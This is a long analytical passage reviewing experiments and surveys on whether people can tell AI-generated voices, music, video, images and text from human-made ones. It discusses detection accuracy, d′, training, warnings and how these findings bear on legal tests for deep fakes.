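In the other task, 300 participants heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.73. This is clearly better than guessing, but they still mistook about four in ten clones for real people.

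Both tasks matter for the European rule on deep fakes. The identity task roughly measures resemblance, and the other is closer to the test of false appearance.

Experiments that ask whether two clips come from the same person also appear to differ on the right answer when one clip is a clone. Barrington and colleagues classify such a pair as "same identity". The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes a similar experiment in which accuracy fell sharply for these pairs, especially when the clone sounded strikingly like the person, so "same" apparently counted as a mistake. A high percentage therefore means something different in each experiment, and listeners may have behaved alike in both.

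The listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues didn't know the speakers, so the results don't show how often a clone would fool the speaker's family. The clips also averaged only about five seconds. By comparison, the robocall that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024 lasted 40 seconds and used a voice most voters knew.

Listeners were better at telling real voices from AI clones when clips were longer and speech was unscripted. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two. Barrington and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. The cloning method may also have contributed, because clones of unscripted answers were generated from automatic transcripts, which may have left out the "ums". Every listener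 in the main study correctly judged six clips, all of them real and five of them unscripted, with audible mouth clicks, hesitations and background noise.

Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who suspect a fraudulent call should keep the caller talking by asking open-ended questions. The advice is sensible, but someone who suspects nothing won't think to follow it.

### Clones and generic voices

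An AI voice can be a clone of a real person's voice or a new voice generated from a chosen age, gender and accent. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared clones with these generic voices, using ElevenLabs to make both. In one experiment, 50 British listeners judged 40 human voices and 40 generic ones. Another 50 judged the same human voices mixed with 40 clones of them, and a third group of 50 heard all 120 voices.

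In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) tested a much wider range of systems, using an online game to collect 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on English speech from 138 systems. The table gives the results of these experiments alongside those of Barrington and colleagues. The d′ values for Lavan and colleagues are averages across listeners, while the others are calculated from the overall percentages.

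| Experiment | AI voices taken for human | Human voices taken for human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 41% | 81% | 1.30 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 29% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 39% | 67% | 0.73 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems only | 39% | 64% | 0.65 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones (all voices together) | 70% | 72% | 0.13 |
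| Lavan and colleagues, clones (without generic voices) | 58% | 62% | 0.10 |

Barrington and colleagues used the same company's cloning tool as Lavan and colleagues, but the two studies' d′ values are far apart. Differences in how they prepared the recordings probably explain much of the gap. Lavan and colleagues regenerated any clones that had obvious flaws, then removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings, including the human ones. A fraudster might well clean up a clone this way, but real callers breathe and hesitate. The cleaning may have removed the clues that helped listeners recognize real voices in Barrington and colleagues' study.

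Whether listeners judge a voice to be human also depends on the other voices in the test. They accepted 81% of the human recordings as human when the other voices were generic, but only 62% of the same recordings when the others were clones. Adding generic voices to the mix of humans and clones raised the share of clones that passed as human from 58% to 70%. A company that wanted its voice to seem more human could include worse voices in the test. This would help much less if the test measured d′, which hardly changed.

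In the game run by Müller and Choong, players recognized 75.4% of the clips from an older type of speech generator but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. (Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells such a service.) Players learned the answer after every clip, which probably raised the overall score. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. But the game deliberately played clips from the more convincing systems more often, so the average is lower than it would be if every system appeared equally often.

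### Why voices tend to be easier

In all three voice studies that Ramos reviewed, accuracy was clearly above chance, compared with three of seven estimates for images and two of 24 for text. In one of them, by Yoon, Oh and Kent (2026), 36 native Korean speakers correctly identified the type of voice in 75.4% of trials. The others are by Barrington and colleagues and by Lavan and colleagues. If Ramos had used the experiment by Lavan and colleagues that included only clones and human voices, where accuracy was about 52%, only two of the three voice studies would have been clearly above chance.

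Ramos suggests that small errors in timing, pitch and prosody (the rhythm and intonation of speech) reveal AI voices. Written text has none of these features. A speech generator has to produce a plausible way of saying each word, as well as plausible words if nobody supplies them.

It is hard to compare media across separate studies because well-made AI voices can be harder to recognize than carelessly made AI images. *As Good as a Coin Toss* tested several media under similar conditions. Participants correctly judged 53.7% of the audio clips and 49.4% of the images, a difference of only about four percentage points.

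*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) describes listeners who couldn't tell AI voices from human ones, even after brief training, although the training led their brains to respond differently to the two. That brain response wouldn't help someone on the phone recognize an AI voice, so a law based on what people can tell should presumably treat those voices as indistinguishable.

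*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that listening tests overestimate people's ability to detect AI voices because the tests remove other cues that affect trust in everyday communication. This is plausible when a call comes from a familiar number or the caller knows personal details about the family. But context can also help the listener detect a fake, for example if the caller urgently asks for payment in gift cards.

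### What the 97% counted

In October 2025, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for the music streaming company Deezer. Deezer (2025) reported that 97% of them "couldn't tell the difference" in a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. Deezer labels AI music and promotes its own detection software, so it benefits if people think they need help identifying it.

According to O'Brien's Verge article *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, participants had to say which of the three tracks, if any, were fully AI-generated, and a single mistake put them among the 97%. Someone tossing a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, so 87.5% of people would fail by guessing.

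The 97% is therefore a share of people, and it can't be converted into a share of wrong answers. The participants' overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 3%, if everyone who failed got all three tracks wrong, to about 68%, if they all got two right. Under this rule, longer tests are also harder to pass. People who judge each track correctly 80% of the time would fail a three-track test about half the time and a ten-track test almost 90% of the time.

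Even so, 97% is worse than 87.5%, and with 9,000 participants, luck can't explain the difference, but a tendency to answer "human" could. If people couldn't tell the tracks apart at all, but called each one AI only a fifth of the time, about 3% would get all three right (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and about 40% of the individual answers would be correct. O'Brien got similar results when he played the same songs to ten people. Only one got everything right, and 43% of the individual judgments were correct. Several of the ten also said that one song was so obviously AI that they thought it was a trap and called it real.

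According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), the survey's three tracks were all rock, and the only human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. One song isn't enough to show how often people mistake human music in general for AI.

The second edition of the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) offers some evidence about ordinary listening. It found that 74% of music streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. According to Deezer's own data, more than 53,000 people joined from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them had at least one such track in their libraries. If both figures applied to the same people, at least 31% would have been wrong about their own playlists. But new subscribers may differ from the people Ipsos surveyed, and someone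 can save a song without listening closely to it.

### Comparing one song with another

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative experiment with 308 listeners. Each listener heard four pairs of unfamiliar songs, one AI and one human in each pair. Reddit users had made the AI songs with the music generator Suno and shared them on the site. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of independent artists' work.

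When listeners picked one song in a pair as AI, they were right 60% of the time. They were right 53% of the time for randomly matched pairs, which is close to guessing, and 66% for pairs that sounded alike. These percentages exclude answers that both songs were AI (20% of all answers), that neither was (16%) or that the listener couldn't decide (7%). Only about 34% of all answers were fully correct. Counting "both" answers, listeners identified roughly 54% of the AI songs but also called 43% of the human songs AI, which gives a d′ of just under 0.3.

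Similar pairs may be easier because listeners can compare two singers in the same style. Listeners often mentioned the vocals in their comments, and accuracy on similar pairs rose to 75% when the songs had lyrics. However, the similar pairs used different songs from the random pairs, which included only five AI songs and five human ones. When Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for some pairs being harder than others, the evidence for an effect of similarity became weak (p = 0.10).

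People can also do worse than chance at telling AI music from human music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 80.4% of listeners called a calm human song AI, and 76.5% called its AI counterpart human. Some took small flaws as a sign of human playing. This was a single comparison, so the result might not hold for other calm songs.

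The choice of generator makes a large difference, as it does for images. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) compared 38 songs from Suno with 38 from Stable Audio. Listeners who had no information about the composer gave Suno's songs an average humanness rating of 3.64, compared with 2.88 for Stable Audio's. These ratings don't show how often people would have mistaken either generator's songs for human music.

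For most songs, this evidence is about authorship. A song that imitates a famous singer's voice also raises a question of authenticity. The experiments on cloned voices are relevant to that question, although they used speech, not singing.

### Video

Video fakes differ in how much of the footage is real. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body, and lip-syncing changes a speaker's mouth to fit new words. Both usually leave the rest of the picture unchanged. A fully generated clip has no original footage, so errors can appear anywhere in the picture. A result on how well people detect one type may not apply to the others.

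In a forced-choice experiment published in March 2026 by Klein and colleagues, observers reliably distinguished AI-generated clips from real clips of the kind that people post online. They did best when they could see the clips, and eye tracking showed that unnatural movement by living things attracted more of their attention than flaws in texture did. A still image can't contain errors of movement, so a generator that makes convincing pictures may make unconvincing videos.

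Observers did worst with sound alone. This may still be consistent with the idea that voices are easier to judge than images. Much of the sound in ordinary clips may be traffic, wind or music, which offers fewer clues than speech, and the comparison here is with video, which contains more clues than still images.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* found much lower accuracy, at 50.7% for video without sound and 54.5% for video with sound. Its participants judged items one at a time, which is harder than choosing between two clips, and this may explain much of the gap. Otherwise, one would expect its participants to be more accurate, because a preprint of the paper dates from March 2024, two years before Klein and colleagues published their results, and older generators usually make cruder videos.

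Sound helped participants tell real videos from fakes. They were correct about 55.9% of the time for 30 videos with sound and 50.7% for the same videos without it. Many social media platforms mute videos by default, so people may first see a fake without sound, when it is harder to recognize.

Clips that mixed real and synthetic parts were even harder to recognize. Participants recognized 49% of the clips in which both picture and sound were synthetic, but only 43.4% of those that combined a synthetic picture with authentic sound. A real voice removes one source of errors and may make the picture more believable. Someone who wants to deceive people therefore has a reason to keep as much genuine material as possible, as in a photograph where AI has added only the floodwater.

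Participants were slightly more accurate on clips in a language they spoke fluently (54.5%) than on clips in a foreign one (51.3%). The gap remained for silent video (52% against 49.5%), perhaps because people know what mouth movements to expect in their own language. Under the European guidelines, a publisher with an international audience might have to consider viewers who don't understand the speaker, but a gap of three points would rarely change whether a video counts as a deep fake.

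Familiarity with the speaker may matter more. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study by Groh and colleagues (2024) in which people distinguished fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time. People did worse with only the sound, though still better than chance. Barrington and colleagues note that most listeners know these politicians well, and that political speeches have characteristic rhythms and content. Viewers could therefore reject a speech because the politician would never say that, without noticing anything wrong with the video. This is a reasonable way to judge authenticity, but it would work less well for fabricated speeches that are in character.

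## Has the ability to tell declined, and how fast?

The most direct evidence of a decline is about images. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, reports that US adults recognize images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only about 54% of the time. Midjourney's first models date from 2022, so recognition fell by about 17 percentage points over three or four years of progress in image generators, or roughly five points a year.

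If the same people judged both sets of images, this drop measures how much the generators have improved, but not how well people did in 2022. Viewers are now more used to AI images, so an early Midjourney picture may have fooled more people when it was new. In that case, people's success at judging images that were new at the time has fallen by less than 17 points since 2022.

The two headline percentages also aren't enough to determine how much ability remains. Das describes 54% as close to chance, which is right if people also call about half of real photographs AI. Sensitivity (d′) would then be 0.10. If they call only 30% of real photographs AI, d′ would be 0.62, about the same as in the Microsoft quiz that Roca and colleagues analyzed.

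The percentages alone also don't show how many images people saw, who picked them or how large the margin of error is. The choice of generators matters especially, because recognition differed by more than 40 points between recent generators in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. A comparison between one company's early models and several companies' later ones could show a steep drop or almost none, depending on which later models it included.

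### Two earlier baselines

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Each person rated voice recordings, faces or short news articles on a scale from "definitely non-human" to "definitely human". Half of the items came from AI, but the researchers didn't tell participants the proportion. The AI articles came from GPT-3 and the AI faces from StyleGAN2. The researchers analyzed the answers of 2,609 people after removing those who answered unusually quickly or slowly or gave every item the same rating.

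*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 137 results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found in searches up to October 2024. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%, which doesn't rule out guessing. The estimate of d′ didn't differ significantly from chance either. The table gives average accuracy in both studies.

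| Medium | US, 2022 | Germany, 2022 | China, 2022 | 56 papers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% | 62.1% (38.2–83.2%) |
| Images | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 53.2% (42.1–64.6%) |
| Text | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% | 52.0% (37.4–65.9%) |
| Video | – | – | – | 57.3% (47.8–66.6%) |

In 2022, people were already close to guessing on almost everything Frank and colleagues showed them. The exception was German audio, which the researchers thought sounded more robotic than the audio in other languages. A test that started with the study's faces would have found no decline, however much generators improved afterwards, because people who already can't tell generated faces from real ones can't get worse at it.

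The 56-paper average is too imprecise to be a good baseline for measuring change. The interval for audio is 45 points wide, so accuracy could have fallen by ten points since then without any later study clearly contradicting the average. The result also depends on the statistic used, since Diel and colleagues got a detection rate of 39% when they pooled odds ratios instead of accuracy. Someone who compared the 55.5% from one year with a figure like 39% from another would see a large drop that was partly or wholly caused by the change in statistic.

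### Why a line through separate studies misleads

Americans are very unlikely to have become more than twice as good at spotting AI images since 2022, but plotting the results of different studies as one trend would suggest that they had. In 2022, participants in the survey by Frank and colleagues recognized about 22% of the AI faces. Das gives 54% for models released since 2025.

The two figures differ for reasons that have little to do with the date. The 2022 survey used faces from a collection whose creators had checked the AI images for obvious flaws and matched each one to a similar real face. Participants also judged most faces to be real, including 74% of the real ones, so the low recognition rate for AI faces partly reflects that tendency.

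Later experiments suggest different trends depending on which ones are included. Three of them suggest a rapid decline. Kamali and colleagues found that people recognized 76% of AI images in the first half of 2024, and overall accuracy was 62% in the Microsoft quiz that August and 54% in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, published in December 2025. But *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* tested people between August 2025 and January 2026 and found an average accuracy of 85%. The studies differed in their curation, practice rounds, participants, photographs and generators.

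A meta-analysis can average out some of these differences, but sorting its studies by publication year doesn't solve the problem. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, which was above chance, but it varied greatly between studies. They tested publication year as one possible explanation for the variation, but a paper's year is a poor guide to the age of the AI system it used, as Ramos's review of text studies showed.

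### One survey, three times

The market research firm Conjointly has come closer to measuring change by running similar surveys in June 2023, October 2024 and September 2025. Lee (2025), in *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, reports the results:

| | June 2023 | October 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images recognized | 56% | 48% | 52% |
| Real images recognized | 57% | 51% | 49% |
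| People who got at least 70% right | 25% | 10% | 9% |
| People confident that they can tell | 31% | 42% | 42% |

These figures imply that d′ fell from about 0.33 in 2023 to roughly zero in 2024 and stayed there, even as people's confidence rose. The 2025 survey had 12 images, so scoring at least 70% meant getting nine or more right. About 7% of people would do that by guessing, close to the 9% who did.

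The survey's weakness is that it used so few pictures. In 2025, Conjointly showed 301 US adults six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a model that didn't exist at the time of the earlier surveys. Recognition of the AI images ranged from 35% for a Venetian canal scene to 74% for a lakeside town. With that much variation, the average for six images will typically miss the generator's true average by nearly six points. If the earlier surveys also used so few, the choice of pictures could easily explain a fall of four points between 2023 and 2025. Lee describes some of the changes as statistically significant, but surveying more people wouldn't remove this source of error.

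### What would measure a decline

A better study would change only the generators and the year. A researcher would write roughly 150 prompts, give them to generators from several years and keep the first image each generator produced for each prompt. The researcher would mix these images with a fixed set of photographs and show them to a sample of adults with set age proportions, using the same question and time limit for everyone. A year later, a new sample with the same age proportions would judge the same items, plus images the newest generators had made from the same prompts.

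The following invented figures illustrate how to read the results. They are the share of AI images that people recognize as AI, if people always mistake 35% of photographs for AI images.

| | 2022 generator | 2026 generator | 2028 generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers in 2026 | 75% | 55% | – |
| Viewers in 2028 | 83% | 64% | 55% |

Each row shows how much harder the newer images are for the same viewers. The images in a column stay the same, so the change from one year to the next shows how much viewers have learned. In both years, people recognize 55% of the images from that year's newest generator, so a survey that tested only current generators would show no change and miss both the generators' improvement and the learning that offset it.

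Each year's test should include several generators. In the portrait data that Kim and colleagues reanalyzed, the same participants correctly classified 80.4% of the ChatGPT faces and 88.9% of the Imagen faces. Both sets date from July 2025, so a researcher who used Imagen one year and ChatGPT the next would find a drop of 8.5 percentage points without any technical progress.

The number of images matters for the same reason. If recognition rates vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 15 points, a researcher needs at least about 140 images from each generator for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop.

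Phone cameras now process pictures heavily, so a fixed set of photographs from 2026 may not resemble the photographs people take in 2030. A small second set of current photographs would show whether this matters. Old AI images can also make new ones look better by comparison, as generic voices did for voice clones. Showing each person images from only one generator would avoid this.

Chatbots are harder to test repeatedly than pictures. A researcher can save an image and show it again in ten years, but a new interrogator needs a live conversation with the old model. The company may have withdrawn that model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. A yearly test of chatbots would need models whose weights anyone can download, or an agreement with the companies to keep old models running.

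### Are people learning?

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* describes detection as a "moving target" because people may learn new clues while generators improve. Participants who reported encountering AI more often tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was modest on phones (0.25) and weaker on computers (0.13).

The evidence for fiction is similar. ETtoday's *AI小說盲測勝過人類作品！讀者得知是ChatGPT後評價反而暴跌* (2026) describes two experiments by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg in which 905 adults each read one human story and one ChatGPT story. Overall, they did no better than chance at identifying the authors. People with more experience of AI were more accurate, but those who considered themselves familiar with fiction were not.

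These correlations don't prove that exposure improves accuracy. For example, people who are good at noticing odd details may enjoy AI tools more. In Conjointly's 2025 survey, people who had used AI tools recognized 53% of AI images, those who knew of the tools but hadn't used them recognized 52%, and those who hadn't heard of them recognized 43%. These differences were within the margin of error.

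Macdonald (2026) reports in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that teaching people which visual clues to look for nearly doubled their accuracy. People learn much less from everyday exposure because nobody tells them which pictures in their feeds were AI-made. Practice alone may not help much either. The 165 participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* completed 233 sessions, and accuracy improved little across repeated attempts.

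People may also become more suspicious without getting better at telling the difference. Frank and colleagues' American participants called only about 24% of all the faces AI in 2022, while the Americans in Conjointly's 2025 survey called about 52% of the pictures AI. The tests are too different to establish a trend, but growing suspicion would be unsurprising after three years of news about deepfakes. More suspicion would lower the share fooled even if d′ stayed at zero.

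### Direction and speed by medium

People's ability to tell AI images from photographs has probably declined since 2022. The evidence includes the comparison by Das and an older study by Lago and colleagues (2022), which Tan and colleagues cite. In the older study, people recognized earlier synthetic faces more readily than newer ones, and sometimes judged the newer ones more realistic than photographs. Five points a year is a reasonable rough estimate of the recent decline, but that rate can't continue for long, because the ability is gone once people label AI images and photographs as AI equally often.

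Some newer generators may already have reached that point for simple portraits. The Nation (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, 80% of participants aged 18 to 34 could identify AI images only half the time. But the poll used only two stock photographs and two headshots from Google's Nano Banana 2.0, so it can't establish a rate for the generator.

People's ability to identify short finished AI texts shows no clear decline, because they were already near chance with GPT-3 in 2022. Readers with more information to judge from have become worse at it. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, readers were much better at identifying answers from GPT-4 than from GPT-5, which OpenAI released about two and a half years later.

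The change in live conversation is larger. Judges never mistook GPT-3.5 for the human in the test that Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues described, but a few years later, judges usually picked GPT-4.5 over a real person when the model played a character. The tests used different instructions and judges, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. With the same minimal instructions, GPT-4.5 passed as the human more often than GPT-4o (36% against 21%), though OpenAI released the two models only nine months apart.

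AI voices have probably become harder to recognize too, but nobody can reliably say how fast. Players in Müller and Choong's game did worse with commercial services than with an older type of speech generator. This suggests a decline but doesn't show when it happened, because the commercial services are a mixture. The 2022 results from American listeners complicate this evidence, because those listeners were already guessing with a system that would sound dated now.

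For video, it is unclear even whether people have become worse or better at telling. Average accuracy was 57.3% in the studies that Diel and colleagues pooled, whereas Klein and colleagues found in 2026 that observers could reliably pick out AI-generated clips. But the observers in the 2026 study had an easier task, a forced choice, and watched fully generated video, not face swaps. There are no comparable results for music from before 2025, but the songs from the first experiments still exist, so a researcher could play them to new listeners alongside songs from current generators.

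## How much depends on who is looking, and on what they have been told?

An average score close to chance can include people who are almost always right. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave nine freelancers the same 60 nonfiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to the same headlines. The four freelancers who didn't use AI for writing recognized 57% of the AI articles but also called about 52% of the human ones AI (a d′ of about 0.1). The five who often used AI for work such as editing and copywriting recognized 93% of the AI articles and called only 3% of the human ones AI (a d′ of about 3.3).

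These five then judged 240 more articles. The AI-generated ones included paraphrased texts and 30 that OpenAI's o1-pro wrote with instructions to avoid the clues the readers had listed. By majority vote, the five misjudged one of the 300 articles they read in total.

Individually, the five readers were right about 91% of the time, but one did much worse with o1-pro, the newest model. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and so recognized only five of 30 ordinary o1-pro articles as AI output and none of the 30 disguised ones. The other four readers usually outvoted this one.

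The readers who didn't use AI for writing suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, while the frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Nobody had trained the frequent users or told them which answers were right.

Five people are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues didn't choose them at random. One of the first five freelancers they hired was nearly perfect at spotting AI articles, so they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But these people edit and write for a living, so their professional experience may matter as much as their use of AI. The articles were also short and in American English, and the AI ones came from models that are now old.

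Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to identify AI output. In studies that Ramos reviewed, 45 licensed mental health clinicians couldn't tell AI advice from experts' advice, and 21 security professionals were right only 57% of the time about phishing-related content. Having read a lot of text while knowing that a machine wrote it probably helps. Someone who cleans up ChatGPT's drafts every day gets this practice, unlike a surgeon who reads manuscripts.

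### Some people have a better eye

For faces, experience with AI seems to matter less than a general visual skill. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026) describes a test that Jason Chow, Rankin McGugin and Isabel Gauthier developed to compare how well individuals detect AI-generated faces. The best predictor of a person's score was how well they could distinguish similar-looking objects, an ability that other research has linked to finding lung nodules in X-rays. Intelligence and experience with AI did not predict scores.

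Ramos reports an average accuracy of 61%, which could mean that everyone did slightly better than guessing or that a few people did very well. Scores on a short test also vary by luck, but people's scores on this one stayed stable when they took it again, so at least some of the variation reflects real differences in ability.

Vanderbilt University also says that skill at recognizing faces didn't predict the scores. According to the study's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Are Naturally Better at Detecting AI Images*, object recognition was the better predictor. That claim is weaker, and easier to reconcile with *Too good to be true*, which tested 36 *super-recognizers*, people exceptionally good at recognizing faces. They outperformed a typical sample by 15%, but a group of motivated, higher-performing volunteers by only 7%. So part of the gap between super-recognizers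 and the public may come from how hard people try.

A follow-up experiment suggests that many people who fail such tests can still see the difference. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) paired poor webcam photographs with ChatGPT faces made to look similar. Most participants consistently separated the two kinds but took the more polished AI faces for real. They made this mistake more often when the two faces in a pair matched in race and gender, even though the same faces appeared in matched and unmatched pairs. People with strong object recognition were more likely to label the faces correctly. The others mainly lacked the knowledge of which kind was which, and a single labeled example might have supplied it.

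### From faces to voices, and from children to the old

Someone who is good at spotting AI-generated faces may be no better than anyone else at spotting AI-generated voices. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports an experiment in which 172 people aged 18 to 30 judged 40 faces and 40 voices. They judged 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices correctly. A person's accuracy on faces explained only about 2% of the variation in accuracy on voices, and this link could have been due to chance.

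The voice test may have been too hard to reveal a stronger link. With 20 real and 20 cloned voices, luck alone would give people's d′ values a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the observed value was 0.45. So most of the variation in people's voice scores was probably luck, which no other test could predict. The experiment is still a good reason not to choose a panel for judging cloned voices by testing its members on faces.

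Asking people how good they are at spotting AI output would work even less well. Participants who were confident about faces were usually confident about voices too, but on voices they tended to be slightly more confident when they were wrong. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, the four readers who did no better than guessing rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

A listener's relationship to the speaker may matter more than general skill. Lavan and colleagues suggest that a voice clone that fools strangers may not convince the speaker's partner or friends, and that musicians and phoneticians may hear flaws that others miss. The listeners in their study knew none of the speakers, so this remains a guess.

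There is little evidence about children. Ramos's review includes one study of them, by Langer and colleagues (2025), in which 37 children aged six to ten judged pictures of objects, art and faces. They did no better than chance, and significantly worse than adults.

The evidence on older people is similar and just as limited. In the experiment by Högemann and colleagues on landscapes and buildings, the odds of a correct answer fell with age among the 104 participants. Education, use of AI tools and work in the media made no significant difference. The study of faces and voices excluded everyone over 30, to avoid recruiting people with hearing loss or declining cognition. This exclusion makes sense for an experiment on perception, but it leaves out some of the people of most concern in the European guidelines on deep fakes.

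### What training can do

If people already notice the right differences but draw the wrong conclusion from them, training should help a lot. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result so far, from an experiment with 45 participants at the Australian National University. When shown two human faces and one AI face, participants picked the AI face 40% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. Guessing would give 33%. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%.

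The training had six blocks of 96 tasks, as Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, describes. In each task, participants saw a face, learned whether it was real, and rated it for one of six qualities:

- symmetry
- proportionality
- attractiveness
- distinctiveness
- memorability
- expressiveness

The AI faces tended to score higher on the first three and lower on the rest. The researchers left participants to work this out from the labeled faces. The whole course takes about an hour, according to Dawel, Mah and colleagues in *People can learn to spot AI faces*.

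Practice with the test doesn't explain the gain. The test used faces that weren't in the training, and people in a control study who took the test twice without training didn't show the same improvement. A Canadian laboratory got equally strong results, and the training also worked online.

However, all the AI faces came from one generator, StyleGAN3, which belongs to the older GAN family. Dawel and colleagues have not yet shown that the skill lasts or carries over to other generators, or that children and older adults benefit. The skill may not carry over to diffusion models, because participants in the study of faces and voices found faces from one such model slightly more distinctive than real ones. Someone who had learned that AI faces are less distinctive would look for the wrong sign in those faces.

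Shorter training produces smaller gains. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, separate groups of people judged StyleGAN3 faces and photographs one at a time. Some groups first had about five minutes of training. They saw six AI faces with visible errors, then judged ten practice faces, learning the answer after each.

| Observers | AI faces recognized | d′ |
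|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 |

The training improved d′ in both groups, but it only brought ordinary people from below chance up to chance. Their recognition rate rose by 20 percentage points partly because they became more willing to call any face AI.

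### What a warning can do

Nearly everyone in these experiments knew that some items might be artificial. People who don't know this may be much less accurate. In the conversation study by Kober and colleagues, accuracy was 85% with a warning and 52% without one.

But the study had only 21 participants. By Ramos's method, the true figure could be anywhere from about 65% to 95% with a warning, and from about 32% to 71% without one. These ranges overlap slightly, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Its direction is plausible, though, because someone who never considers that their partner might be a machine has no reason to look for signs of it.

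According to what psychologists call *truth-default theory*, people assume that what they see and hear is authentic until something makes them suspicious. In the study of faces and voices, people tended to answer "real" even when they knew about the fakes. Its researchers suspect that this tendency is stronger in everyday life and that people detect far fewer fakes there than in laboratories. If they are right, most published accuracy figures are too high for a law about viewers who have not been warned.

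Warning people doesn't always enable them to tell AI from humans. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's test were warned but still picked GPT-5 as the human more often than not. The 85% in the conversation study may be due as much to the chatbot being easy to recognize as to the warning.

### Judging together

People can also pool their judgments. Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community, post pictures, videos and recordings and argue about whether AI made them. Some posters already know the answer and send it privately to a bot, which publishes it after 12 hours with an estimate of what the commenters believed. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, analyzed 285 such posts and found that the community was right 72% of the time.

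The group recognized 95 of 119 AI items (80%) but also called 55 of 166 real ones AI (33%), which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Individuals had a close score in the main experiment by Kamali and colleagues. This comparison can't show whether groups beat individuals, because the items were different and people who set a challenge for a community of enthusiasts probably choose hard ones.

The community also became more suspicious, apparently without getting better at telling AI items from real ones. Over about a year, the odds that it would call a real item AI rose by roughly 16% a month. It also correctly identified a larger share of AI items over time, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy didn't fall significantly.

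Some of the group's success comes from investigation rather than perception. In about 4% of the comments that gave reasons, someone had traced the item to its source, for example by finding the original photograph. Such evidence was 4.3 times as common in the bot's summaries of the discussions. One person who searches for a picture can settle the matter for everyone, even though the picture may still look completely real to all of them.

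Pooling answers without discussion works only if people are individually better than chance. Suppose five people vote and their mistakes are independent. If each is right 91% of the time, like the frequent AI users, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. If each is right 42% of the time, like untrained ordinary people picking the StyleGAN3 face from a pair, the majority will be right only about 35% of the time. In practice, mistakes aren't independent, because the same convincing face fools many people, so pooling usually helps or hurts less than this. This may be why pooling helped people detect AI faces in one experiment cited in the study of super-recognizers but didn't help typical observers in another.

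### Which observer, and under what conditions?

These results mean that "people can't tell" is incomplete unless it specifies which people. Consider a StyleGAN3 portrait that a company uses as the photograph of an invented customer. Based on the averages in the table, about 69% of untrained ordinary people would think such a face was real, compared with 36% of trained super-recognizers. If a regulator tested the portrait on the untrained group and the company tested it on the trained one, both could run honest experiments with correct results and would still disagree about whether it needed a label. Better experiments wouldn't settle this because the two sides are testing different groups, so the legislature has to specify whose perception counts.

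Several statutes specify an observer, such as an ordinary or reasonable person, but they specify much less about the conditions, which may determine whether that person recognizes a fake. An ordinary person who has just read "some of these pictures are AI-generated" is still ordinary. On some readings, so is one who has had an hour of training, although legislators presumably didn't intend to include that person.

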